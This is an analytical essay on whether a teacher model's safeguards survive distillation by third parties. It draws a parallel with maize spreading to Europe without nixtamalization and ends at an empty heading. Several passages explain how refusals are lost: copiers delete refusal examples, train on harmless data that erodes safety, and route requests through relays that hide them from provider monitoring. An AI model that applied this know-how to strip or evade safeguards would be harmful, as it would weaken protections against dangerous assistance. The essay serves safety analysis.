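# Indirect diffusion through intermediaries: whether a model's safeguards survive when a third party distils its outputs into a second model

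## What distillation is and what counts as a safeguard

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and rivals use it to copy abilities that would cost far more to develop independently. The developers of the two models need not have any contact, because a third party can collect the teacher's answers and pass them on. Cultural geographers use the term indirect diffusion for the spread of a trait through an intermediary between groups that never meet. Abilities do pass between models in this way. It is less clear whether the teacher's safeguards (whatever keeps it from giving harmful help) also pass to the student, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a safeguard.

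### Training a language model and selling access to it

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another. Developers set these weights in stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes them. In pre-training, the training program runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous ones.

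A model's habits come from post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an answer the developer wants the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is learned like any other kind of answer the raters preferred.

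Most users of the strongest models don't have access to the weights. They send text to the provider's servers through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets another program send requests and receive answers automatically and in bulk. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Access to the weights determines how much of the teacher a copier can see, and later how much the student's users can change.

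### Distillation step by step

*KDFP* (2026), a technical paper on distillation, traces the method to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 generated synthetic data from large models and trained smaller classifiers on it. Distilling a language model takes four steps.

The student's developer begins by choosing prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, points out that the choice and volume of prompts let a developer target particular skills. A developer who wants a good programming model asks programming questions and may never raise a dangerous subject.

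A script then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Collectors especially want the teacher's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Many providers hide it for that reason, and collectors write prompts to draw it out.

The developer then discards some of the collected outputs, such as duplicates and wrong or poor answers. CNAS notes that a strong model can also do this filtering, and can grade the student's own attempts later in training. When filtering, the developer can also delete all refusals or decide to keep them.

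Finally, the developer fine-tunes the starting model, which is the student before any training on the teacher's outputs. The starting model has usually been pre-trained already, and it has often had safety training too, which another company may have designed. The student's later behaviour can therefore come from the teacher's outputs, the starting model, or an interaction of the two, and testing only the finished student cannot show which.

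*SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, writes the last step as a formula. Let *T* be the collected data set, each entry a prompt *x* with the teacher's answer *y*. Training looks for student weights θ that make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *q* is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer given the prompt, and the formula averages over the data set. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each answer token adds to the loss, while prompt tokens do not. A token the student assigned probability 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one it assigned 0.9 adds about 0.11.

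The formula has no term for safety, so it treats an entry where the teacher refuses to help the same as one where it sorts a list. A refusal that is not in *T* contributes nothing. *T* can also be small. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading teacher.

### Text alone or internal probabilities

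Before each token, a teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text shows only the one that it then produced. Training on the text alone is black-box distillation. White-box distillation also uses the probabilities, or the activity inside the network. Hinton and colleagues introduced the version with probabilities in 2015. The student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution *p*, by making small the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that falls to zero when the two distributions agree:

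$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the possible next tokens. An invented case shows what the text leaves out. Suppose that, faced with a borderline request, the teacher gives probability 0.7 to a token that opens a refusal and 0.3 to one that opens a helpful answer. A white-box student trains on both numbers. A black-box student trains on whichever answer came out, and its developer would have to send the same prompt many times before the ratio became visible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, uses the field's phrase "dark knowledge" for the information that API distillation loses in this way.

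Newer white-box methods have the student write its own text and then score that text with the teacher's probabilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that these methods all need the teacher's probabilities over a vocabulary that both models share. Closed models do not expose those probabilities, so an outsider who wants to copy one has to work from its text. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read its probabilities directly. From here on, "distillation" without a qualifier means the text-only kind.

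### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Much distillation is ordinary. Leading laboratories distil their own models to sell smaller ones, and CNAS mentions that OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distillation. Stanford's Alpaca was an academic project, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* lists it among the earliest models built on another model's outputs.

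The *Issue Brief* (February 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, makes the usual distinction between authorised and "adversarial" distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within one company or uses an open-source model under a permissive licence. In adversarial distillation, malicious actors train on a teacher's outputs to replicate its capabilities, often through covert or indirect access and often in breach of the developer's terms.

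That definition mixes permission with motive and leaves cases in between. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model on a chatbot's answers against the terms of service has no permission and no malice. A business customer who uses a provider's own distillation tool has permission, but works neither inside the provider's company nor with an open-source model. CNAS defines the adversarial kind more narrowly, as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. For the question of safeguards, permission alone is the simplest test, so distillation here is unauthorised when the teacher's developer has not allowed it, whether or not it is legal. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that discussions of distillation too often assume it is theft.

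Permission affects what the student's developer has to work with, though not the loss formula. A company distilling its own model can use the teacher's internal probabilities, add the safety examples it wrote for the teacher, and put the same filters in front of the student. An unauthorised copier has only the teacher's answers and whatever safety work it chooses to do itself.

### Four kinds of safeguard

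Developers protect a model with layers of safeguards because one layer may catch what another misses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts these layers by whether they act in training, at deployment, or afterwards. For distillation, it is more useful to sort them by where they are located.

Trained refusal is a model's learned habit, stored in its weights, of declining harmful requests. The model may well have the dangerous knowledge it declines to give. Developers strengthen the habit with adversarial training, which means attacking the model and training it to resist. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries, so a student model that is as safe as its teacher can still fail. Anyone who holds the weights can also easily train refusal away. Casper,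 O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

An output filter is a separate system that blocks harmful text before it reaches the user, and providers often pair it with a filter on incoming requests. Both run on the provider's servers, separately from the model itself. For example, the AI company Anthropic says that two products it launched in June 2026 share the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in one of them. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some requests to Fable in its place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*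 (2026) lists these as certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests, and requests that look like distillation. Someone collecting Fable's outputs who triggered this safeguard would get the weaker model's answers instead.

Providers apply monitoring and access rules through their accounts and contracts. These safeguards include identity checks, limits by country, terms of use, and searches for suspicious patterns across many requests. As Casper and colleagues stress, they all depend on the provider standing between the user and the model, so none of them apply to weights that someone has downloaded. Even with closed models, providers don't see everything. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS notes that Anthropic may see little or nothing of it.

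The simplest safeguard is a lack of dangerous knowledge, since a model cannot explain what it never learned. Developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, or try to remove knowledge later with "unlearning" algorithms, which so far have not been robust. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, but also one in which it was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific domains than for simple tendencies such as toxicity. When filtering works, it is hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training.

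Someone who only collects answers meets these safeguards very unevenly:

| Safeguard | Where it resides | What the collector receives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The teacher's weights | Written refusals, if the prompts provoke any |
| Output filter | The provider's servers | A block notice, or another model's answer |
| Monitoring and access rules | The provider's accounts and contracts | No text; at worst a closed account |
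| Missing knowledge | The teacher's weights, as a gap | Vague or wrong answers on the missing subject |

Of the teacher's outputs, only refusals and block notices contain protective behaviour that a student can imitate. If the student's developer leaves the block notices in the training data, the student could in principle learn from them to refuse requests itself. A gap in the teacher's knowledge is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the model the student is built from may have learned the missing subject in pre-training.

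### Three kinds of chain

An intermediary is any person, company or model that stands between the teacher and the final student. Chains differ in what the intermediary does.

A relay passes requests to the teacher model and returns its answers. Suppose a laboratory works in a country where the provider does not sell access. It sends its prompts to a reseller, whose server forwards them under the reseller's own accounts and returns the answers within seconds. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of such proxies, which they call "transfer stations". The relay hides the laboratory's identity, so the provider applies its customer rules to the reseller instead. The teacher's refusals and filters still act on every request, because the prompt has to reach the model.

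A store collects a teacher's outputs and passes them to someone who never contacts the teacher. For example, a university group might ask the teacher 20,000 questions and post the answers online in a file. A year later, a start-up might download the file and fine-tune its own model on it. The teacher's safeguards could act only when the group asked its questions, and closing the group's account afterwards would not remove the file.

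In a succession, a third model is trained on the second one's outputs. For example, company B distils company A's model and releases the student's weights, and company C then distils B's model. C's model learns a refusal from A's model only if B's model learned it first and repeats it in response to C's prompts. CNAS expects this pattern among Chinese developers, who can freely distil from one another once one of them has copied an American model.

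Real chains can combine the three. For example, a reseller that keeps copies of the traffic passing through its servers is both a relay and a store.

### Two questions in one

Whether the safeguards survive can mean two things. The first is whether the student behaves as safely as the teacher. Researchers can measure this with the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with harmful content. They need the rate for the teacher, the student and the starting model, which is the student before distillation. Suppose the teacher complies with 2% of harmful requests, the student with 15% and the starting model with 40%. The student is then less safe than its teacher but much safer than it was before distillation. If the starting model had complied with only 5%, distillation would have made it less safe.

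The other question, about protection, is whether the teacher's safeguard still keeps dangerous ability from people who use the student. A low harmful-compliance rate is not enough to establish this. A student might refuse exactly as often as its teacher and yet be an open-weight model with no filter, no monitoring and a refusal habit that its users can train away. If it has also learned the teacher's skill at finding software flaws, the protection is lost even though the refusal behaviour carried over perfectly. Conversely, a student that refuses nothing may add little danger if the copied answers taught it only to write polite customer emails.

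Public warnings tend not to distinguish between refusal, which is trained into the model, and the filters and account rules that the provider runs around it. The Frontier Model Forum says that copiers can replicate a model's capabilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, goes further and calls illicit copies "unlikely to retain those safeguards". This is almost true by definition for filters and account rules, since they never leave the provider, but for refusal it is a testable prediction. Anthropic supports its account of the copying with payment patterns, request metadata and timing, but reports no safety test of any of the resulting models.

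## Indirect diffusion in cultural geography

Since the late nineteenth century, geographers and anthropologists have studied how traits pass between peoples. A trait is anything people can learn or obtain from one another, such as a crop, a tool, a belief or a recipe. Their work includes well-documented cases in which a useful trait spread across continents without the practice that made it safe.

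### Direct, forced and indirect diffusion

Geographers commonly distinguish three mechanisms of diffusion by the kind of contact between groups. In direct diffusion, neighbours trade, intermarry or fight, and pick up each other's habits. People on both sides of the Canada–United States border play hockey, which began in Canada, and baseball, which is popular in American culture. In forced diffusion, a conqueror imposes its customs on the people it rules, as the Spanish did when they converted indigenous peoples of the Americas to Christianity. In indirect diffusion, customs pass from one group to another through an intermediary, without direct contact between the two groups.

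The textbook example of indirect diffusion is the spread of Mexican food to Canada through the United States. This is a simplification, since Mexicans and Canadians also meet directly. But a Canadian who first ate tacos at an American restaurant chain learned about them from an intermediary, which chose the dishes and may have changed them.

The same example includes a safeguard that survives indirect diffusion. Manufacturers make corn tortillas from maize cooked with lime (the alkaline mineral), a treatment that helps prevent a deficiency disease. A Canadian who buys a packet gets this protection without knowing about it, because the maize has already been treated. Europeans began with seed maize, which does not carry this protection.

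### From Frobenius to Kroeber

The German ethnologist Leo Frobenius usually gets credit for introducing the concept of cultural diffusion, in an 1897–98 publication on the West African *Kulturkreis*, or culture circle. But Wescott (1998), in *Types of Cultural Diffusion*, dates the word "diffusionist" to 1893, when it meant a scholar who believed that most folklore came from an Old World centre such as Egypt or India. Frobenius's teacher, Friedrich Ratzel, had compared African and Melanesian bows and argued from small similarities in their construction that they had a common source. Frobenius extended the argument from single objects to whole complexes of traits, which he thought had spread together.

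If traits do move in complexes, a crop should tend to arrive with the customs that surround it, including the protective ones. Few anthropologists now hold the strong version of this view. Grafton Elliot Smith took it to its extreme from 1911, when he began tracing all major inventions to ancient Egypt. According to the encyclopedia article *Diffusion, Cultural*, the American anthropologists around Franz Boas accepted in the 1920s that traits pass between cultures, but stressed that borrowing is selective and depends on circumstances. On their view, a safeguard is no more likely than any other custom to be borrowed along with the crop.

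Boas's student Alfred Kroeber added a further possibility in 1940, stimulus diffusion. In this process, a people accept the general idea of a system but have to supply the content themselves because of what Kroeber called "difficulties in regard to the transmission of the concrete content of the system". Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1940*, a collection of article summaries, summarises his two main examples. Eighteenth-century Europeans admired Chinese porcelain but could not simply reproduce it, so they experimented with the materials they had until they succeeded. In 1821 a Cherokee man, now usually known as Sequoyah, created a script for his language after seeing how useful writing was to white Americans. He had never learned to read English, but he borrowed many of its letter shapes and gave them entirely new sounds.

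A safeguard could spread in this way too. An AI developer that notices commercial chatbots refusing dangerous requests can write its own refusal training. Its model would be safer because of their example, even though it was not trained on any of their outputs.

### Maize and nixtamalization

Farmers in southern Mexico domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago. Mesoamerican cooks later developed nixtamalization, and the earliest evidence is equipment from Guatemala's southern coast from 1500 to 1200 BCE. The cook heats dried kernels for a few minutes to an hour in water made alkaline with lime or wood ash. The kernels steep for up to a day before the cook washes them and removes the loosened hulls. The treated maize is easier to grind, and the meal forms a dough.

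The nutritional benefit is harder to see. People need niacin (vitamin B3), which they can absorb from food or make from tryptophan, a component of protein. Untreated maize provides too little of either in usable form, so people who eat little else can develop pellagra, a disease that causes inflamed skin, diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. Revilla, Alves and colleagues (2022), in *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe*, cite measurements in which alkaline treatment freed 8% to 65% of the niacin from a chemical bond. Other nutrition researchers attribute the protection against pellagra mainly to better absorption of tryptophan.

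Within the Americas, the treatment generally spread with the crop. By about 900 CE it had begun to reach what is now the south-eastern United States, where cooks used wood-ash lye to make hominy, a dish of boiled, hulled kernels.

Europe received only the crop itself. Columbus brought maize to Spain in 1493, and Brandenburg, Mary-Huard and colleagues (2017), in *Independent introductions and admixtures have contributed to adaptation of European maize*, cite letters recording that Spain gave maize to the Vatican in 1494. They sequenced the genomes of 67 maize lines from Europe and the Americas and found evidence of two separate introductions, one into southern Europe and one of hardier maize from northern North America. An illustration by the German herbalist Fuchs suggests that the northern type had arrived by 1542, according to *Genetic diversity of maize landraces from the South-West of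 France*.

European cooks used maize in recipes they already had, and Revilla and colleagues give several examples. Portuguese bakers made maize bread by a recipe for millet bread that appears in twelfth-century documents. Northern Italians used maize for polenta, a porridge the Romans had made from barley. People in the Basque Country transferred their word for millet, *artoa*, to maize. None of the older recipes had an alkaline step, and Europeans did not add one.

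Maize reached much of Africa through intermediaries. Westengen, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Spatial Structure and Climatic Adaptation in African Maize*, describe one plausible route from Seville to Venice, Egypt and the Nile Valley, then through Sudan and Chad to Nigeria. Portuguese and Dutch ships also brought maize to the West African coast, probably from Brazil and the Guianas. The researchers compared 48 samples, nearly all African, and found that a group of varieties from northern Sudan clustered with a traditional Spanish one. This fits the overland route, but a single Spanish sample is weak evidence. The historical record does not settle the matter either, since *Phylogenetic relationships and genetic diversity of Tunisian maize landraces* gives both Spanish Muslims and Turks as possible carriers to North Africa.

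Local names for maize often refer to an intermediary. Westengen and colleagues note that a widespread Nigerian name for maize, *masar*, is the Arabic name for Egypt, and that a Kiswahili term means "Indian sorghum". Germans called maize "Turkish wheat". Such names can mislead about the route. *Pellagra*, a German-language history of the disease, dates maize's arrival in Italy from Turkey to the mid-seventeenth century, about 150 years after the Vatican letters. Brandenburg and colleagues thought the Italian lines in their sample most likely descended from a mixture of Spanish and other European maize, though one of their tests for this was equivocal.

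Pellagra appeared long after maize did. Maize became popular on the coast of north-western Spain after 1630, and in 1735 the physician Gaspar Casal observed pellagra among poor peasants around Oviedo, in the same part of the country. The disease later became endemic in France, Romania and elsewhere, and by the 1880s it affected more than 100,000 people in Italy.

Doctors took a long time to find the cause of pellagra. They first suspected sunlight, among other things, because the rash appears on exposed skin. The biochemical review *Balancing NAD+ deficits with nicotinamide riboside* also lists the atmosphere, infection and heredity as early suspects. Geography provided a better argument. *Remarks on Pellagra*, a nineteenth-century medical article, reports that a Dr. Ballardini told a congress in Milan that pellagra had followed maize from region to region. Places exposed to the other supposed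 causes, but without maize, had no pellagra. This comparison did not show what was wrong with maize, and some researchers concluded that the grain carried a poison or a disease. Joseph Goldberger's work implicated a deficiency of B vitamins only in 1926, according to *Pellagrous encephalopathy presenting as alcohol withdrawal delirium*. Koehn and Elvehjem isolated niacin more than a decade later, some two centuries after Casal's observation.

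European settlers in the United States rarely adopted nixtamalization either, and pellagra became endemic among the southern poor in the early twentieth century. A more varied diet and niacin added to flour later replaced the missing safeguard and largely ended the disease there.

### Why the treatment stayed behind

A farmer could see within one season how well maize grew. Revilla and colleagues link its adoption in north-western Spain to repeated food crises in the seventeenth century, when the existing crops could not feed a growing population. Farmers could also grow maize equally well without knowing the treatment used to prepare it.

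The harm was slow and uneven. Pellagra requires a diet of almost nothing but maize, and it took generations for large numbers of poor Europeans to depend on the crop that heavily. According to the French physician Roussel, whose findings *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* summarised in the nineteenth century, the disease did no great damage in Italy until the mid-eighteenth century, and nobody observed it in France until 1818. People who also ate meat or beans could eat untreated maize for years and stay healthy, so anyone who suspected the grain would have found many healthy people eating it.

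Nobody understood the main reason for the treatment, including the people who practised it. A Mesoamerican cook could truthfully have said that the lime softened the hulls and made a better dough. These advantages mattered less in Europe, where watermills could grind hard grain and many bakers mixed in wheat or rye to hold the loaf together. A sensible European who judged the treatment by its known purposes might well have skipped it.

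Intermediaries explain only part of the loss, because Spaniards dealt directly with people who grew maize and still brought the grain home without the treatment. One reason may be that Columbus collected his maize in the Caribbean, more than two decades before Spaniards conquered Mexico, where nixtamalization was an everyday practice, so the first collectors may never have seen it. Intermediaries made the loss harder to repair, since a Sudanese farmer whose maize had come through Venice and Cairo had no Mesoamerican cook to consult. For AI models, this suggests that a student could lose a safeguard even when its developer collects the teacher's answers directly, and that each additional intermediary makes it harder to notice what is missing.

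### Cassava and the question of frequency

Cassava, a starchy root from South America, is a less exact comparison. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. Peoples of the north-west Amazon remove most of the cyanide by grating, washing and squeezing the root, letting it stand, and then cooking it, which can take several days. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa in the sixteenth century, and it became a staple across much of the continent.

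Effective detoxification is common in Africa. Many cooks soak the roots for several days until they ferment. West Africans grate, ferment and roast them to make gari, a coarse meal. Historians partly credit formerly enslaved people who returned from Brazil in the nineteenth century with spreading this method. So Africans who adopted the crop borrowed some protective techniques and worked out others themselves.

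Cassava eaters had a warning that European maize eaters lacked, because badly prepared bitter cassava tastes bitter and can cause vomiting or even death within hours. But partial processing can remove the bitterness and prevent immediate poisoning while leaving enough cyanide to do slow damage. Protection against immediate poisoning was therefore widespread, but protection against the slow damage was much less reliable. Konzo, an irreversible paralysis of the legs, occurs in poor communities that eat insufficiently processed cassava and little protein. The doctor Giovanni Trolli described it in the Belgian Congo in 1938, and later researchers in the same country linked cases to families who had shortened the soaking.

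These two crops can't be used to estimate how often safeguards are lost, in crops or in AI models. Historians know about untreated maize because it led to epidemics, but they can easily overlook foods that arrived with their safe preparation, because those left no outbreak to record. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the crops and tools that needed a protective practice where they originated, then count how many kept it elsewhere. Spain, Italy and Romania are also not three independent failures, because maize spread within Europe from places where the treatment was already missing. In North America, the treatment did spread with maize, in the form of hominy. The history of maize still shows that a useful trait can spread for centuries without its safeguard.

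### Inheritance or independent invention

When two peoples share a trait, they may have got it from a common source or invented it separately. AnthroBase's *Boas on the Limitations of the Comparative Method* reproduces a passage in which Boas wrote that we should presume independent origin when distant peoples have single traits in common. Fire, the bow and the belief in a future life occur in so many places that finding one of them in any two places is little evidence of a common source.

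The German ethnologist Fritz Graebner proposed criteria for overcoming that presumption, most fully in his *Methode der Ethnologie* (1911). Under his criterion of form, likenesses between objects are evidence of a connection only if the objects' function and material do not explain them. An arrow needs a point, so two peoples with pointed arrows may be unconnected. If both also tie on the feathers with the same unusual knot, though many other knots would hold as well, a common source becomes more plausible. The criterion of quantity concerns the number of such likenesses.

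Simple arithmetic shows why quantity matters. Suppose that each likeness has probability *p* of arising without any contact, and that the likenesses are independent of one another. The probability that all *n* of them arose that way is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

With *p* at 0.1, one likeness is weak evidence, but five together would arise separately only once in 100,000 cases. This figure assumes that the likenesses are independent of one another. People who like a certain knot will use it on their fishing nets as well as their arrows, and counting both overstates the evidence. A scholar who compares thousands of customs across hundreds of peoples will also find some striking matches by chance.

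Stimulus diffusion is especially hard to test because the borrowed idea may take a form that doesn't resemble the original. Kroeber warned that people could use the principle to justify "wildly speculative leaps of historic fancy".

Genetic evidence meets Graebner's criteria much better than most artefacts do. Brandenburg and colleagues compared more than 22 million positions at which the DNA of their maize lines differed, and 86% of these lay outside genes. Most such differences have little or no effect on how the plant grows or tastes, so when two lines share many of them, common descent is a far better explanation than similar growing conditions.

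By the same reasoning, a student model's refusal to help with a nerve agent is weak evidence that it inherited anything from the teacher, because refusal has an obvious function there. The evidence would be much stronger if the student also repeated odd features of the teacher's phrasing across many unrelated refusals.

### Blaut's critique

The geographer James Blaut attacked the assumptions behind much of this tradition in *Diffusionism: A Uniformitarian Critique* (1987). He argued that diffusionists divide the world into a few inventive centres, above all Europe, and a large periphery where people mostly wait for innovations to arrive. Anyone who starts from that picture will explain change in the periphery by diffusion before looking for local invention, and will treat the recipients as passive. Blaut proposed starting instead from the assumption that people everywhere are about equally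 capable of invention. A scholar would then have to show that a trait had come from outside and explain why people had adopted it.

This is a strong objection to Elliot Smith's Egyptian theory, and to histories in which progress always flows outward from Europe. It is weaker against the view that particular traits have spread in particular cases. Defenders can point out that Boas's school already emphasised selective borrowing in the 1920s, and that in Kroeber's account the recipients do most of the inventing. The evidence for the spread of maize consists of letters, dated crops and DNA, and does not depend on ranking peoples by inventiveness. Maize also moved from the Americas to Europe, the opposite of the direction Blaut complained about.

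Blaut's emphasis on the recipients helps explain why nixtamalization was lost. European cooks actively adapted maize to their own mills, breads and porridges, and their methods did not include the treatment. African cooks who learned to detoxify cassava were just as active, yet many ended up with a working safeguard.

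## What theory predicts about training on another model's outputs

The history of maize shows that a useful trait can spread without its safeguard, but we can't predict from it when this will happen. Theory can be more definite about distillation, because it works by a known formula. Training directly shapes the student's behaviour only on the kinds of prompt that someone sent to the teacher. On other kinds, the student's behaviour depends on its starting model and on how the training generalises. A result from research on language evolution suggests that in a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, the first teacher's habits fade and the learners' own tendencies take over.

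### Matching the teacher's answers

Distillation lowers the student's average loss, −log *q*(*y* | *x*), over the *N* collected pairs of a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer *y*. The loss is large when *q*(*y* | *x*), the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer, is small.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, derive this loss from a more ambitious aim, which is to match the teacher's whole distribution *p* over possible answers. For a single prompt, the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time over whole answers:

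$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first logarithm depends only on the teacher, so training can ignore it. The remaining part is the student's average loss over every answer the teacher might give. There are too many possible answers to add up, so developers use one sampled answer in place of the sum, which gives the loss above. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise explains, token by token, that distillation reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers when only the text is available.

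This procedure can copy the teacher's caution quite accurately on prompts that the collection covers well. In the earlier example, the teacher refuses a borderline request with probability 0.7. If the collector sends many similar requests, about 70% of the answers will be refusals, and the loss is smallest when the student refuses at the same rate.

The collector's sampling settings can make the student behave differently from the teacher. Temperature controls how often a model picks its less likely tokens. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 would raise the teacher's probability of opening with a refusal from 0.70 to about 0.80, so the student would be more cautious than the teacher normally is. If the teacher usually helped, the same change would make the student less cautious. Yan and colleagues measured how temperature affects the student's ability, using 50,000 mathematics answers sampled at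 each of these two temperatures. The answers sampled at 1.0 were more varied and harder to learn from, but they produced the better student, by 1.4 and 4.2 points on two sets of competition problems.

### Prompts that nobody sent

If all *N* prompts are harmless, two students can give identical answers to every one of them even though one refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other explains it. Their losses are equal because the nerve agent request is not among the prompts, so minimising the loss does not favour the safer student.

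By the same argument, a careful teacher and a reckless one would produce the same data set, and therefore the same student, if they gave the same answers to the *N* prompts. Real teachers rarely agree word for word, however, and when a student shares its teacher's starting model, a theorem shows that training on even unrelated answers pulls the student towards the teacher. Otherwise, the student's response to a harmful request depends on how its starting model responded and on how far training on other prompts changed that response.

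*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, uses a formula for this spillover. After one small training step on prompt *x* with answer *y*, the student's log-probabilities for the next token on a different prompt *x′* change by approximately

$$\Delta \log q(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

The step size is η. *G* measures how far the student's prediction was from the training answer, and *A* converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probability. *K*, the important term, measures how much the network's responses to the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. If *K* is zero, learning to answer *x* does not change the student's response to *x′*. The paper applies the formula to the first token of the answer, because whether a model refuses or helps depends largely on how its answer begins.

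Nearly all harmless answers begin helpfully. If a recipe request and a nerve-agent request overlap even slightly in *K*, thousands of training steps on recipes could make a helpful opening more likely for both. So distilling only harmless answers could leave the student less safe than its starting model.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this kind of erosion, which also occurs in fine-tuning without distillation. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes an explanation for why training on mathematics problems can break a model's refusals. At first, the weight changes have almost no component in the directions that affect safety, but the loss surface is curved, so later steps can turn towards those directions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes "elasticity" in its survey of explanations. On this account, pre-training used far more data than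 safety training did, so further fine-tuning quickly pulls the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a model trained on just 100 harmless examples still recognises harmful requests, but that the training disturbs the late part of the network that turns this recognition into a refusal. This would explain why a few safety examples can restore the behaviour. It also means that a copier could repair much of the damage with little extra training, provided the starting model had already learned to refuse.

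### What happens to each safeguard

For trained refusal, the third party's choice of data matters more than the teacher's character. The student can learn to refuse from the data only if the third party sends the teacher harmful prompts and keeps the refusals.

Deleting the teacher's refusals is worse for the student's safeguards than leaving out the harmful prompts. Suppose a collector sends 1,000 borderline requests, receives 700 refusals and 300 helpful answers, and deletes the refusals. In the remaining data the teacher always helps, so the student minimises its loss by never refusing such requests. The student can then be much less safe than its teacher on these prompts, even though the teacher wrote every training example.

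Newer training methods can strengthen the effect in either direction. *SODA* points out that ordinary imitation never shows the student what to avoid. It therefore pairs each of the teacher's answers with the starting model's own answer to the same prompt and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. If the teacher refuses a harmful request that the starting model helped with, this should directly suppress the harmful answer. But if the teacher answers a borderline request that the starting model refused, the training makes refusal less likely.

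When a filter screens the teacher's outputs, the student learns to imitate the teacher and filter together. Any refusal it learns from block notices in the data is a new behavior trained into its own weights, and no separate program checks its answers.

A student model cannot learn the provider's monitoring, even if it imitates the teacher's outputs perfectly. A provider might close an account because one customer sent hundreds of suspicious requests in a week. That decision depends on the customer's identity and the pattern across requests, but the training data contain neither, and the loss scores each answer given only its own prompt.

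A teacher model cannot pass on dangerous knowledge that it lacks, but distillation does not remove that knowledge from a student that already has it. Training on the teacher's vague answers could teach the student to answer vaguely while the knowledge remains in its weights. The student will reliably lack the knowledge only if it also lacked it before distillation, which is why some experiments remove knowledge from the teacher and then distil the teacher into a new, untrained model.

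### Long chains and the learners' prior

Relays and stores add intermediaries but no extra training, so everything above applies to them unchanged. In a succession, each student becomes the next teacher, and small losses can accumulate. Language evolution researchers have studied this process since around 2000 under the name iterated learning. Each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers the rule that produced them, and then generates examples for the next.

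Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end if the learners use Bayes' rule. Each learner has a prior, *P*(*h*), which gives the probability of each hypothesis *h* before it sees any data. After seeing data *d*, it calculates the posterior

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

and picks a hypothesis at random with these probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. For a student model, the prior would stand for the starting model's existing habits, together with anything that training makes easier to learn.

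They proved that a long chain of such learners ends at the prior, whatever the first learner did. The central step is short. Suppose that at some point the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior. Their data then occur with probability *P*(*d*), and the next learner adopts *h* with probability

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

because the probabilities of all possible data under *h* add up to 1. So the prior reproduces itself, and standard results on Markov chains (processes in which each state depends only on the one before) show that the chain approaches it from any starting point. The proof assumes that all learners share a prior and that the chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. If refusing models always refused, complying models always complied, and every prompt in the data were harmful, a single example would settle the matter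 and refusal would persist for ever.

### A chain of refusing and complying models

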